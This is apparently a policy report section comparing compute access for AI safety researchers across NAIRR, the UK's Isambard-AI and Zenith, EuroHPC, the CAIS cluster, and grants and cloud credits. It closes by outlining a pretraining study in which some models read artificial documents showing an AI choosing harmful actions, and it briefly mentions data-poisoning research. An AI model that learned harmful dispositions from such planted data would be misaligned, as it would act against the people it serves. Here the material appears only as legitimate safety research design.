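NSF doesn't expect to match the frontier labs. Ellen Zegura, then acting head of its computing directorate, said NSF would be "priced out of" some capabilities at the very highest end. She argued that NSF should instead give many researchers access to the next level down, because new and disruptive ideas are more likely to come from a broad group. FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* also reports her view that this works only if researchers stay "in shooting distance" of the top, because otherwise they can't take an idea from a first test to a large scale.

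For much safety research, NAIRR meets this condition. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter open-weight model with LoRA would use only a small part of DeltaAI, and ordinary fine-tuning would use about a third of Vista. *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a guide from UCR Research Computing, recommends NAIRR for jobs that need hundreds of GPUs at once, which few campuses can run. Access to that many GPUs matters for studying problems that may appear consistently only in very large models, such as emergent misalignment from insecure code.

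The case is weaker for pre-training. The table compares some of the studies priced earlier with the compute NAIRR's 1,360 H100-class GPUs could supply in a year, and shows how long each study would take if it could use all of Vista.

| Study | H100-hours | Share of NAIRR's yearly H100 time | Time on all of Vista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and steering a 32-billion-parameter model | 600 | 0.005% | 1 hour |
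| Pre-training a 1-billion-parameter model, 12 runs | 9,200 | 0.08% | 15 hours |
| Pre-training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, 12 runs | 74,000 | 0.6% | 5 days |
| Pre-training a 70-billion-parameter model, four runs | 1.6 million | 13% | 110 days |
| Pre-training a model the size of the largest Llama 3, one run | 31 million | 260% | 5.8 years |

An allocation of 24,000 H100-hours would easily cover the 1-billion-parameter study, but only about four of the 12 runs at 6.9 billion parameters, or 6% of a single run at 70 billion. Researchers can't get around this by combining results from many small allocations, because a model pre-trained on a third of the data is a different, weaker model. If NAIRR only makes allocations of this size, nobody outside industry will use it to study how the choice of pre-training data affects the safety of a large model.

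But large allocations would leave less compute for many other researchers. The four runs at 70 billion parameters would use as much H100 time as 67 average projects, and might answer only one question. NSF and San Diego also describe NAIRR's success mainly by how many projects and people it has supported, and one very large project would add almost nothing to those numbers.

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group, made up about 71% of the users of NSF's national machines and used about three-quarters of the computing time. These figures mostly predate NAIRR, but they show that opening a machine to everyone doesn't spread its use evenly.

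The 6.9-billion-parameter study is the most realistic compromise. It needs three to four times as much GPU time as the "excellent" sample request, but would take well under 1% of NAIRR's yearly H100 time. If NSF set aside 10% of that time for projects of this size, it could support about 16 a year. Studies at 70 billion parameters would need either Horizon or much larger single awards, of the kind the UK already makes on Isambard-AI.

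## What do Isambard-AI and other public machines outside the United States offer?

A single project on Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, can receive up to 1.4 million GPU-hours, enough to pre-train a 70-billion-parameter model three times. That is nearly 60 times the average NAIRR allocation estimated above. But the government reserves its largest research awards for subjects such as fusion and medicine. Safety researchers' most reliable route to the machine is through AISI, which has its own share of the computing time.

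### The machine and its first year

Isambard-AI is the larger part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's group of public AI supercomputers. It has 5,448 GH200 Grace Hopper chips, the same kind that NAIRR's Vista uses. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* gives the layout as 1,362 nodes with four chips each. A few researchers began using a small first phase in late 2024, and the full machine opened to users in August 2025.

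Isambard-AI was the 11th-fastest machine on the TOP500 list in November 2025. *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) reports that a year later it was 15th and the Bristol team was seeking money to build a bigger machine in the field opposite.

If every chip ran all year, Isambard-AI would supply

5,448 × 8,760 hours = 47.7 million GPU-hours.

Isambard-AI can supply four times as many GPU-hours a year as NAIRR's five H100-class machines combined. Renting that much time at $3 per GPU-hour would cost about $143 million. xAI's 2024 cluster had 18 times as many GPUs as Isambard-AI.

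Isambard-AI cost £225 million and served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. The average project therefore had at most 48,000 GPU-hours, about twice the NAIRR estimate. Actual use varied widely. A team in Manchester took two days on eight GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours, to adapt a weather model to predict air pollution. Another project used 50,000 GPU-hours to build over 600 financial forecasting models, and a group at University College London used more than half a million to train language models for Welsh, Gaelic and other British languages.

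Every call for access to Isambard-AI has drawn more demand than the machine could meet. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications from start-ups in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours. Supplying that much would occupy all of Isambard-AI for 17 months. Because the compute is free, though, the companies probably asked for more than they would have bought.

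### Four ways to get time

The easiest route is Gateway, which gives a team up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, sets out the terms in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. A staff member lightly reviews each application, checking what is new about the project, what it will produce and how it supports government priorities. Staff then sort them into three tiers and award time to the top tier first, partly by lottery, with priority for people who haven't used AIRR before. Successful teams should be on the machine about a month after applying. A team that has used over 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%.

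Gateway provides no money, and some applicants have to contribute their own. When a small non-academic organisation does a feasibility study or industrial research, the compute can make up at most 70% of the project's eligible costs. If UKRI valued 10,000 GPU-hours at $30,000, the project would have to cost at least $43,000, and the organisation would pay the other $13,000. A safety nonprofit that UKRI treated as non-academic could probably cover its share by counting its researchers' salaries.

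Small companies can instead use Rapid Access, which offers up to 20,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes Rapid Access as support for developing AI products before they go on sale, so it suits a company that makes monitoring software better than a group that publishes research.

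Larger projects have to wait for a call with a deadline. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July 2026, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project, for use over 6 or 12 months. It had 8 million GPU-hours in total, enough for five projects of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum. That total was about 17% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year.

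Each applicant to the open call reviews up to five other applicants' proposals and is disqualified for missing the review deadline. The government divides applicants into pools so that nobody can improve their ranking by marking down a competitor. An academic project needs a leader at lecturer level or above, so a doctoral student can't lead one.

The team must also have used GPUs before and must show that its research can't progress without more of them. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a pilot call the year before, similarly required applicants to give some evidence that their progress was "limited by scale of compute, not expertise". These requirements favour groups that have already outgrown their own machines, much as NAIRR's reviewers do.

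The fourth route is for start-ups. Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund that invests in British AI companies, offers each successful applicant up to 1 million GPU-hours, according to its *Procurement* page. In June 2026, the government doubled the total compute set aside for these companies.

### What could each allocation train?

By the conversion used throughout, 10,000 GPU-hours is

10,000 × 1.44 × 10^18 = 1.44 × 10^22 FLOP.

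Training a 7-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 7 × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so a Gateway award could train one on about 340 billion tokens, slightly more than the Pythia models were trained on.

The table shows the largest model that researchers could pre-train with each award at 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, pre-training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. The last column shows how many times they could train Pythia-6.9B with the award, at the 6,144 GPU-hours per run implied by Khandelwal and colleagues' benchmark.

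| Award | GPU-hours | FLOP | Largest model, one run | Pythia-6.9B runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 11 billion parameters | 1 |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 | 2.9 × 10^22 | 15 billion | 3 |
| Open call, minimum | 50,000 | 7.2 × 10^22 | 24 billion | 8 |
| Sovereign AI, maximum | 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 110 billion | 162 |
| Open call, maximum | 1,400,000 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 130 billion | 227 |

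A safety experiment usually compares several models, so the last column is the more useful one. A Gateway award covers only one run at 6.9 billion parameters, which leaves nothing to compare it with. At 1 billion parameters, the award covers all 12 runs of a study with four versions of the data and three random seeds. The same study at 6.9 billion parameters takes about 74,000 GPU-hours, or 5% of the open call's maximum. An average NAIRR allocation could cover only a third of that larger study.

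Four runs at 70 billion parameters would take 1.6 million GPU-hours, just over the maximum. A team could complete three, enough to compare three versions of the training data with one seed each. But it could not tell whether a difference came from the data or from chance, and Schreiber and Goldstein's two seeds did disagree at this size.

A team that reached only 20% of peak speed would get half as many runs. The GH200's conventional processor also uses a different design from the Intel and AMD chips in most servers, so teams have to rebuild some software before it will run.

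The largest award is still only about 5% of the compute that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model, 10% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and under 1% of its estimate for xAI's Grok 4. Training the Llama model would take about 200 days on all of Isambard-AI.

Fine-tuning is much easier to fit into an award. Updating every weight of a trillion-parameter model takes 200 GPUs, which is 50 of Isambard-AI's nodes, or less than 4% of the machine. A ten-hour job would use 2,000 GPU-hours, so even a Gateway award could cover five of them. The difficulty would be getting 50 nodes at the same time.

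One of the University of Bristol's success stories is Prima Mente, a start-up working on dementia that has access to 1 million GPU-hours through the Sovereign AI fund. The university says the start-up's latest model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 80 trillion tokens. By the formula, training it would take 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 33 million GPU-hours. Either the model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, or much of the training happened elsewhere, or the published figures are wrong. So the parameter count alone is poor evidence of what a million GPU-hours can achieve.

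### Where does safety fit in?

The original plans for Isambard-AI favoured safety research. When the UK government announced the machine's funding in 2023, it promised priority access for the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team set up that year to study the risks of advanced AI. The Taskforce soon became AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, and the science ministry, DSIT, repeated the promise in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, an April 2024 slide deck by two members of the Isambard team (Williams and Alam, 2024), listed AISI among the bodies with a share of the machine. It also summarised draft access rules, which included "AI safety and understanding" among the kinds of research that would get time.

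The large calls since then have not listed safety among their priorities. The first, the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), offered 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours for materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI that helps make scientific discoveries. The 2026 open call had the same priorities.

AISI kept its share, and DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees it a dedicated track for testing models, trying to break their safeguards and analysing the risks of the most advanced systems. AISI decides how to use the time without going through the calls. DSIT did not specify how many GPU-hours the guarantee covers. Each 1% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity is about 480,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than it takes to pre-train one model with 70 billion parameters. With 5%, AISI could run the four-model study and have a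 third of its time left.

Outside researchers can benefit from this share by working with AISI. Two of the ten projects in the University of Bristol's collection are on safety, and both involved pre-training models. In one, Geodesic Research, with AISI as a partner, studied how stories about AI in the training data affect a model's behaviour. AISI was a leader of the other, a study of data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The university doesn't say which route supplied the GPU-hours, but AISI's own track seems the most likely. AISI also offers compute to grant-holders through its Alignment Project.

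A safety group with no connection to AISI has a harder time getting access. Gateway is its most realistic option, because UKRI's list of suitable topics includes algorithms that resist attacks, explain their decisions or detect bias. The group must still explain how its project supports the government's missions or industrial strategy, which are mostly about economic growth, health and energy. Someone working on attacks against AI systems could point to defence or digital technology. Research on whether models deceive their developers is harder to justify this way, although an official could reasonably accept that British industry needs AI it can trust.

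In the open call, AI safety projects would fit best under "AI for scientific discovery", which includes new algorithms and software tools. An interpretability method might qualify if the team tested it on, for example, a model used in biology. But the reviewers are other applicants, most of whom presumably work on the listed sciences and may know little about AI safety. A fusion physicist might not see why a team should get a million GPU-hours to pre-train three large models on different amounts of fiction about AI.

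Safety start-ups have a clearer opening. Sovereign AI lists "trust & assurance" among its focus areas, and its separate scheme for government contracts includes a challenge on adopting AI agents safely. But the first six companies to receive compute had other aims, judging by their descriptions in the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. They included the maker of a coding assistant, a biology lab and a company that makes AI cheaper to run.

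The British arrangement's big advantage over NAIRR's is that it guarantees safety research time on a large machine, under people who understand the subject, even when ministers choose new themes for a call. But AISI alone decides which large safety experiments get that time. Researchers who disagree with AISI about what matters, or who want to check its findings at full scale, have to compete with fusion and medicine. The government could fix this by adding safety to the open call's list of themes. A safety project of the maximum size would take 17.5% of the 2026 budget, leaving noticeably less for other fields, but a 12-run study at 6.9 billion parameters would take less than 1%.

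### Zenith, cloud credits and the twentyfold expansion

AIRR also includes machines at the University of Cambridge. The first, Dawn, had 1,024 Intel GPUs. In January 2026, the government announced another £36 million to make it six times as powerful with AMD chips, according to IT Pro's *Dawn, one of the UK’s most powerful supercomputers*. The resulting machine, Zenith, replaced Dawn in the Gateway route in October 2026. The University of Cambridge's *DSIT Minister attends launch of Cambridge Zenith AI supercomputer* describes Zenith as a single machine for both scientific simulation and AI.

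Zenith could be better than Isambard-AI for studying the largest open-weight models. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* lists eight MI355X GPUs per node. AMD gives each of these 288 GB of memory, so a node has

8 × 288 GB = 2.3 TB.

A trillion-parameter model at 16-bit precision takes 2 TB of memory. It fits on one Zenith node but would need four nodes of eight H100s. An Isambard-AI node has about 864 GB, including the slower memory attached to its conventional processors. Each MI355X also has about two and a half times the peak 16-bit speed of an H100, yet Gateway offers the same 10,000 GPU-hours on either machine. However, many researchers have written their code for NVIDIA chips and would have to adapt it to run on Zenith.

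The UK government has also begun buying cloud computing. Its *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 of credit each, enough for about 180,000 H100-hours at $3 an hour. Applications were open for one week in July 2026, with a ballot planned if too many companies applied. Engineers at the Hartree Centre, a public computing centre, help companies that need it. Universities couldn't apply, although cloud computing would suit researchers who need a few GPUs immediately.

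The main promise is to make AIRR twenty times as large by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. DSIT describes this as growth from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS", a unit that makes the capacity sound larger than it is. Dividing 21 exaFLOPS by Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips gives 3.9 × 10^15 operations a second per chip, four times the H100's 16-bit peak. This per-chip figure matches the chip's rating for 8-bit numbers with half of the multiplications skipped.

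In chips, the target is easier to understand:

20 × 5,448 = about 109,000 GH200s.

That is close to the 100,000 H100s that xAI had in one cluster in 2024. If the expansion succeeds, it will be all of Britain's public AI compute in 2030, and many fields will share it. The increase in training compute could be less than twentyfold, because newer chips have even higher ratings for 4-bit numbers and the government could count those to reach 420.

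The next large machine may also do less for pre-training than its price suggests. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) invites organisations to host a £750 million system, with a first phase in early 2028 and full service in the 2029–30 financial year. DSIT plans to spend £400 million of this on new or specialised hardware, mainly for inference. The remaining £350 million has to pay for conventional chips, the data centre and its infrastructure. The machine would be well suited to testing AI agents, but researchers who want to pre-train models would depend on the conventional chips.

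A separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh, planned for 2027, will run both simulations and AI. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a long dispute between the current government and its predecessor over whether anyone had set aside the money for it.

### Switzerland, Canada and the EuroHPC machines

Switzerland has more public AI compute than Britain and a much smaller population. Alps, which the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre runs in Lugano, has more than 10,000 GH200s, about twice as many as Isambard-AI. The Swiss academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey was probably looking forward to this machine. Researchers at Swiss institutions can apply for time on it.

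Swiss universities used Alps to train Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, this takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4.4 million GPU-hours, three times the largest award in Britain's open call. Apertus is a general-purpose model, not a safety project, but its developers released the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so safety researchers can study how the model's behaviour relates to its training data. They can't do this with Llama or Qwen.

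Canada is still building up its capacity. Its 2024 budget committed C$2 billion over five years to a sovereign compute programme, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers and up to C$300 million to help small and medium-sized companies pay for compute. The public supercomputers matter most to university safety researchers.

In the rest of Europe, the largest machines belong to EuroHPC, a partnership through which the EU and other European countries buy supercomputers. Its biggest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200s, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. EuroHPC is also paying for new machines designed for AI. One of these, Lumi-AI, will cost about 50% more than Isambard-AI did (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*).

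Researchers in the participating countries can apply to EuroHPC for time on its machines. EuroHPC has also set up AI Factories, centres that offer access to these machines and technical help, mainly to start-ups and small companies but also to researchers. The developers of the Turkish legal models described earlier trained them on MareNostrum 5, a EuroHPC machine, which shows that a small team from outside the EU can get time. DSIT confirms that British researchers and companies also have access through the UK's membership, so a British safety group that fits none of AIRR's priorities can try EuroHPC instead.

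## What do philanthropic and company grants of compute add?

Philanthropic and company grants provide far less compute than NAIRR or Isambard-AI, but funders reserve much of it for safety research, so applicants don't have to compete with fusion or medical researchers for it. The best-known source is a free cluster that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, runs for outside researchers. With 256 A100s, it had about 1.5% of Isambard-AI's capacity. Other funders give cloud credits, free use of a model, or money for GPUs.

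### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

CAIS launched the cluster in February 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* describes 32 nodes in Oracle's cloud, each with eight 80 GB A100s. The network between nodes carries 200 gigabits a second per GPU, half the speed of the one Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model but fast enough for large jobs. If all 256 GPUs ran for a year, they would supply

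256 × 8,760 hours = 2.24 million A100-hours,

which is equivalent to about 710,000 H100-hours and would cost $2.2 million to rent at 2026 prices.

The cluster now appears to be much smaller. A Center for AI Safety (CAIS) page still listed 256 A100s in September 2025, but a later version lists 80 GPUs. CAIS doesn't seem to have explained the change, and its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, features the cluster without giving a size. One possible reason is a lack of money, since a nonprofit that uses cloud machines has to keep paying for them.

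The original cluster had 20.5 TB of GPU memory, enough to fine-tune all the weights of a trillion-parameter model. If the remaining 80 GPUs are also 80 GB A100s, they have 6.4 TB, just too little to do the same for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. They could still fine-tune a trillion-parameter model with LoRA.

Few researchers can apply to use the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compute cluster. CAIS accepts new outside applications only from people with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. An earlier, now closed application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, described the cluster as "primarily for professors" because capacity was limited. Doctoral students usually get access through their supervisors. According to CAIS's *Getting Started*, the head of the research group has to contact the cluster's administrators.

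Researchers who do get access have more freedom than on most public machines. The Center for AI Safety sets no limit on the GPUs or GPU-hours an approved project can use. The project's leader can add up to four collaborators, or more with permission. Access lasts for one or two four-month periods, which end soon after the main machine-learning conference deadlines. The leader must report on the research at the end of each period and can ask for an extension. Whether it is granted depends partly on what the team has produced. Early-career researchers and people on training programmes typically get access to only some of the nodes.

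In practice, the queue limits how much compute a project gets. The scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs and to groups that have recently used the cluster heavily. Jobs stop after 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer run. Even a job on all 256 GPUs would use only about 12,300 A100-hours in that time, less than two-thirds of what it takes to pre-train Pythia-6.9B. A team can save its progress and rejoin the queue, but the cluster suits fine-tuning and interpretability better than long pre-training runs.

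Storage is limited too. The Center for AI Safety's *Storage* lists limits of 500 GB per user and 1 TB per group, unless staff approve more. A group would need an exception to keep its own modified copy of a trillion-parameter model at 16-bit precision. Staff reduce the problem by keeping shared copies of popular models, and they usually handle requests for others within a day.

They also fix problems that a small research group might not have the time or skill to diagnose. WEKA's *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud* reports that GPUs on the CAIS cluster sat idle while slow storage fetched their data. WEKA sold CAIS the replacement, so its claim of a 90% saving on storage costs should be treated with some caution, but the problem is common.

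About 200 people were using the cluster for 63 projects by November 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety. The center's *AISN #45* (2024) reports that the cluster had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers by the end of 2024, including 77 papers that year. Dividing a full year's capacity by 77 gives 29,000 A100-hours per paper, worth $29,000 at 2026 prices. The typical paper probably used much less, because some of that capacity sat idle or went to unpublished work.

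### Who pays for it?

CAIS asks users to acknowledge the cluster with a sentence that mentions its "sponsors" but doesn't name them. General donations probably paid for much of the cluster. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave CAIS $5.16 million in November 2022, three months before the cluster opened, according to its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. It gave another $4.03 million in 2023. Neither grant was specifically for the cluster.

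In October 2023, Open Philanthropy made a final award of $1.87 million to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* describes as about one year of operating support. Losing such a large funder could have forced CAIS to shrink the cluster, but the timing fits poorly, because CAIS was still reporting 256 GPUs almost a year after that money should have run out.

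Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of tax filings, lists $13.0 million in grants to CAIS in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $9.2 million of this, which exactly matches the first two Open Philanthropy awards. OpenAI's foundation gave $333,333. Schmidt Sciences may now pay for some of its grantees' compute, which would explain why only they can apply.

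### Money, credits and remote models

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also gives individual labs money for compute. Its largest known awards supported the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who works on AI safety. It first granted Hofvarpnir Studios $1.44 million over three years to build and maintain a cluster for the lab, with access for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* records a further $2.59 million over three years, granted in May 2025, for the lab to buy compute itself.

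At $3 an hour, the second grant would pay for 860,000 H100-hours, enough to run 33 GPUs continuously for the three years. That is about 12 average NAIRR allocations a year for one professor, his students and other Berkeley researchers, and few safety groups have anything similar.

Schmidt Sciences' AI Safety Science programme, announced in early 2025, gave $10 million to 27 projects and arranged for CAIS to supply GPUs and OpenAI to supply model access. Grantees can therefore spend the money on salaries and still run large experiments.

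The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025, works in a similar way but on a larger scale. It started with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million, along with up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. At $3 per H100-hour, those credits would buy about 2.2 million hours, three times what the CAIS cluster could supply in a year at its original size, though Amazon may charge more. According to the Schmidt Sciences announcement, the other partners include Anthropic, UKRI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and the project will also seek venture capital for companies that sell safety tools.

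Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists also contribute to the AI Safety Fund, which totals over $10 million according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Those four companies founded the Forum, an industry body. Its fund gives researchers money, which they can spend on compute if their project needs it.

Company credits for individual researchers are usually much smaller. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 for queries to its models. At $10 per million tokens, that pays for 100 million tokens, enough for more than 600 runs of Schreiber and Goldstein's sentence-completion test but only 100 attempts by an AI agent that uses a million tokens per task. Anthropic has a similar programme for safety and alignment research. Google Cloud has offered academics up to $5,000 in credits, and doctoral students up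 to $1,000. Some cloud companies also contribute through NAIRR.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) takes a different approach. NSF funds this service, which a team at Northeastern University leads, to let researchers study the internals of large open-weight models without renting GPUs. It works in four steps:

1. NDIF loads a model onto its own GPUs and keeps it running.
2. A researcher writes a short program on an ordinary computer, specifying which internal activity to record or change.
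3. The program goes to NDIF, which runs the model on the researcher's text and makes those changes as it processes each layer.
4. NDIF sends back only the results the researcher asked for.

Many NDIF users can share one copy of a model, so nobody has to pay for GPUs that sit idle while they plan their next experiment. This suits work like Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' introspection study, which involved no training. It works less well for fine-tuning all of a model's weights, because each researcher would need a separate copy. Users are also limited to the models NDIF chooses to host.

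### What would $100,000 buy?

The table compares what a funder could provide for $100,000 in each form. It assumes that a fifth of the money for a shared cluster goes to staff and storage, and that cloud credits buy GPU time at Nebius's October 2026 on-demand price. The last row assumes that a service like NDIF rents four nodes to run a trillion-parameter model at 16-bit precision.

| Form of help | Price | What $100,000 buys | Suits |
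|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cluster with staff | $1 per A100-hour | 80,000 A100-hours, equal to about 25,000 H100-hours | Groups without engineers, and short jobs on many GPUs |
| Cloud credits | $4.50 per H100-hour | 22,000 H100-hours | Urgent or irregular work |
| Money to rent GPUs | $3 per H100-hour | 33,000 H100-hours | Long projects by experienced teams |
| Credits for a closed model | $10 per million tokens | 10 billion tokens | Tests of a model's behaviour |
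| Free remote use of an open-weight model | $96 an hour for four nodes | 43 days of use, shared by everyone | Reading and steering a model's activity |

A cash grant buys the most GPU time and is the only kind that can also pay a salary. A reinforcement-learning run on a 70-billion-parameter model with long tasks takes about 25,000 H100-hours, so a team with $100,000 in cash could finish it and have $25,000 left. A team with the same amount in cloud credits would run out before finishing. On the shared cluster, the run would use the whole $100,000 allocation, but the cluster's staff could help keep it running.

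How much compute a cash grant buys depends on the market price. In January 2026, $100,000 would have bought about 50,000 H100-hours, 50% more than in August. Cloud credits also buy less if the provider raises its prices, and the team can't spend them at a cheaper competitor. An allocation in GPU-hours provides the same amount of compute even when prices rise.

The remote service costs less per researcher when several people share it. Twenty researchers who each rented four nodes to run their own copy of the model would spend $100,000 in 52 hours, while the same money would keep one shared copy running for 43 days. They could probably share that copy without much waiting, because most of them would spend far more time writing code and studying results than running the model.

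A funder that wants to help many researchers could get the most from a hosted model, as long as the researchers' experiments don't involve training. Credits for closed models are better for testing the products that people use. Neither can replace a cluster for a group that needs to train 20 versions of a model and compare them.

### Could subsidised compute speed up capabilities?

Compute that a funder provides for safety research might also help companies build more capable AI. The amount is too small to matter by itself, since xAI's 2024 cluster could do as much computing in about seven hours as the original CAIS cluster could in a year. But a good idea from a small experiment can spread to every lab. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop to make models follow people's wishes, also made ChatGPT a much better product. Researchers who learn to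 train large models on a subsidised cluster may also later take those skills to a frontier lab.

CAIS tries to limit this by excluding work that improves general capabilities, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks, reasoning and decision-making, and work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable. Staff must approve each project in advance, and anyone who uses the cluster for something else can lose access temporarily or permanently.

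The rule is easy to apply in some cases. Suppose one team tries to stop a model from inventing facts by training it on more facts, and another by training it to admit when it doesn't know. The rule excludes the first project, because it makes the model safer only by making it more knowledgeable, and should allow the second.

CAIS's own research suggests that such judgements are often difficult. Its 2024 paper *Safetywashing* compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and training compute, and found that most of the benchmarks were highly correlated with both. A reviewer who approved any project that promised a better safety benchmark score would therefore let through a lot of ordinary capability research. But a high correlation doesn't prove that a particular method makes models more capable. Newer models tend to do better on almost everything, so scores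 on two benchmarks can rise together even if a method affects only one of them.

Testing each finished method directly would be more informative. The team could measure the model's general ability before and after applying the method, using tests unrelated to the safety problem. Anthropic's automated researchers had to do something like this to show that their methods did not make a model significantly worse. CAIS would need to look for improvements as well. But staff approve projects before any of these results exist.

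The papers that CAIS lists as supported by the cluster suggest that it has supported some work close to or beyond the limits of the rule. VisualWebArena, by Koh, Lo and colleagues, introduced a benchmark for a general capability, completing visual tasks on websites. Another paper, by Springer, Kotha and colleagues, improved a general capability. It found that repeating a text in a model's input produces more useful numerical representations of the text, which can improve search. Perhaps the teams had approval for related safety projects, or CAIS accepted a safety argument that isn't obvious from the results.

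Even research that clearly fits the rule can be useful to developers. Berglund, Tong and colleagues used the cluster to study why a model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". They didn't fix this weakness, but publishing it helps anyone who wants to. CAIS could exclude this kind of work too, but it would then lose research on how models learn and fail. Its present rule is a reasonable way to turn down projects whose main benefit is a more capable model, though it can't prevent companies from using what the remaining projects discover.

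### Can researchers criticise the companies that support them?

A researcher who depends on a company's credits might avoid publishing results that would embarrass it. Even if the company never made a threat, the researcher might choose a safer topic for fear that it wouldn't renew the credits. The risk is greatest when a company supplies free access to the model under study. It is smaller with cloud credits but still exists, because cloud companies have interests in AI labs. Amazon, for example, provides the Alignment Project's credits and is a major investor in Anthropic.

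There is little direct evidence on whether compute credits change what safety researchers publish. Drug research gives reason for concern, because trials funded by the manufacturer reach favourable conclusions more often than other trials. But a drug company often designs the trial and owns the data, which gives it much more influence than an AI company gets from a few thousand dollars of credit.

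CAIS is a counterexample, though a weak one. It received the $333,333 from OpenAI's foundation in 2024, the same year its advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most capable models. OpenAI publicly opposed the bill. OpenAI's grant made up less than 3% of the total in Grantable's records, so CAIS could afford to lose it. A doctoral student whose whole thesis depends on one company's credits is in a weaker position to oppose that company.

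Funders can reduce the risk by keeping companies out of decisions about individual grants. AISI leads the Alignment Project, so a public body separates the researchers from the companies that contribute. Similarly, a separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the AI Safety Fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would wind down, and the Forum itself announced the fund's latest grantees. NAIRR's option to hide some proposals from companies also reduces the risk.

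Philanthropy isn't fully independent of the labs either. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, took part in Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, as did Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, another major funder of AI safety. A researcher who turned down company credits and took a grant from one of these philanthropists would still be funded by someone who had invested in a frontier lab, though the investments don't show that any of them favours Anthropic when giving grants.

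Disclosure helps readers judge such connections and takes little effort. CAIS's standard acknowledgement states that the opinions in a paper are the researchers' own, but it would be more useful if it also named the sponsors. Companies could also provide credits for a fixed period and promise in writing that they will not withdraw them over unfavourable results or require approval before publication.

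Researchers can stay independent of a company by paying for access themselves. Small tests may cost only a few dollars, but a study that needs billions of tokens is expensive. A funder that wants outsiders to check companies' claims could cover that expense in cash, even when the company offers access for free.

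## Which safety studies has shared compute made possible?

The clearest example is a study of how text about AI affects models trained on it, by Geodesic Research, a nonprofit in Cambridge, England. Each full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, twice a Gateway allocation on Isambard-AI. A study of data poisoning used even more compute, but it is unclear how much of that came from public machines. Most of the other safety research that can be traced to shared clusters used existing models and could have run on one university node.

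### Do models learn to misbehave from text about AI?

During pre-training, language models read a great deal about AI, including science fiction in which machines turn on people and research papers about deceptive models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this text makes models behave worse. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters that had trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called mid-training. The main comparison had four versions:

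- One model read ordinary text, with whatever it contained about AI.
- For another, the team used a list of keywords to remove most text about AI. This took out 9.3% of the pre-training documents, and the team filled the space by repeating others.
- A third read the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which an AI chooses to do something harmful.
- The last read the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which an AI behaves well under pressure.

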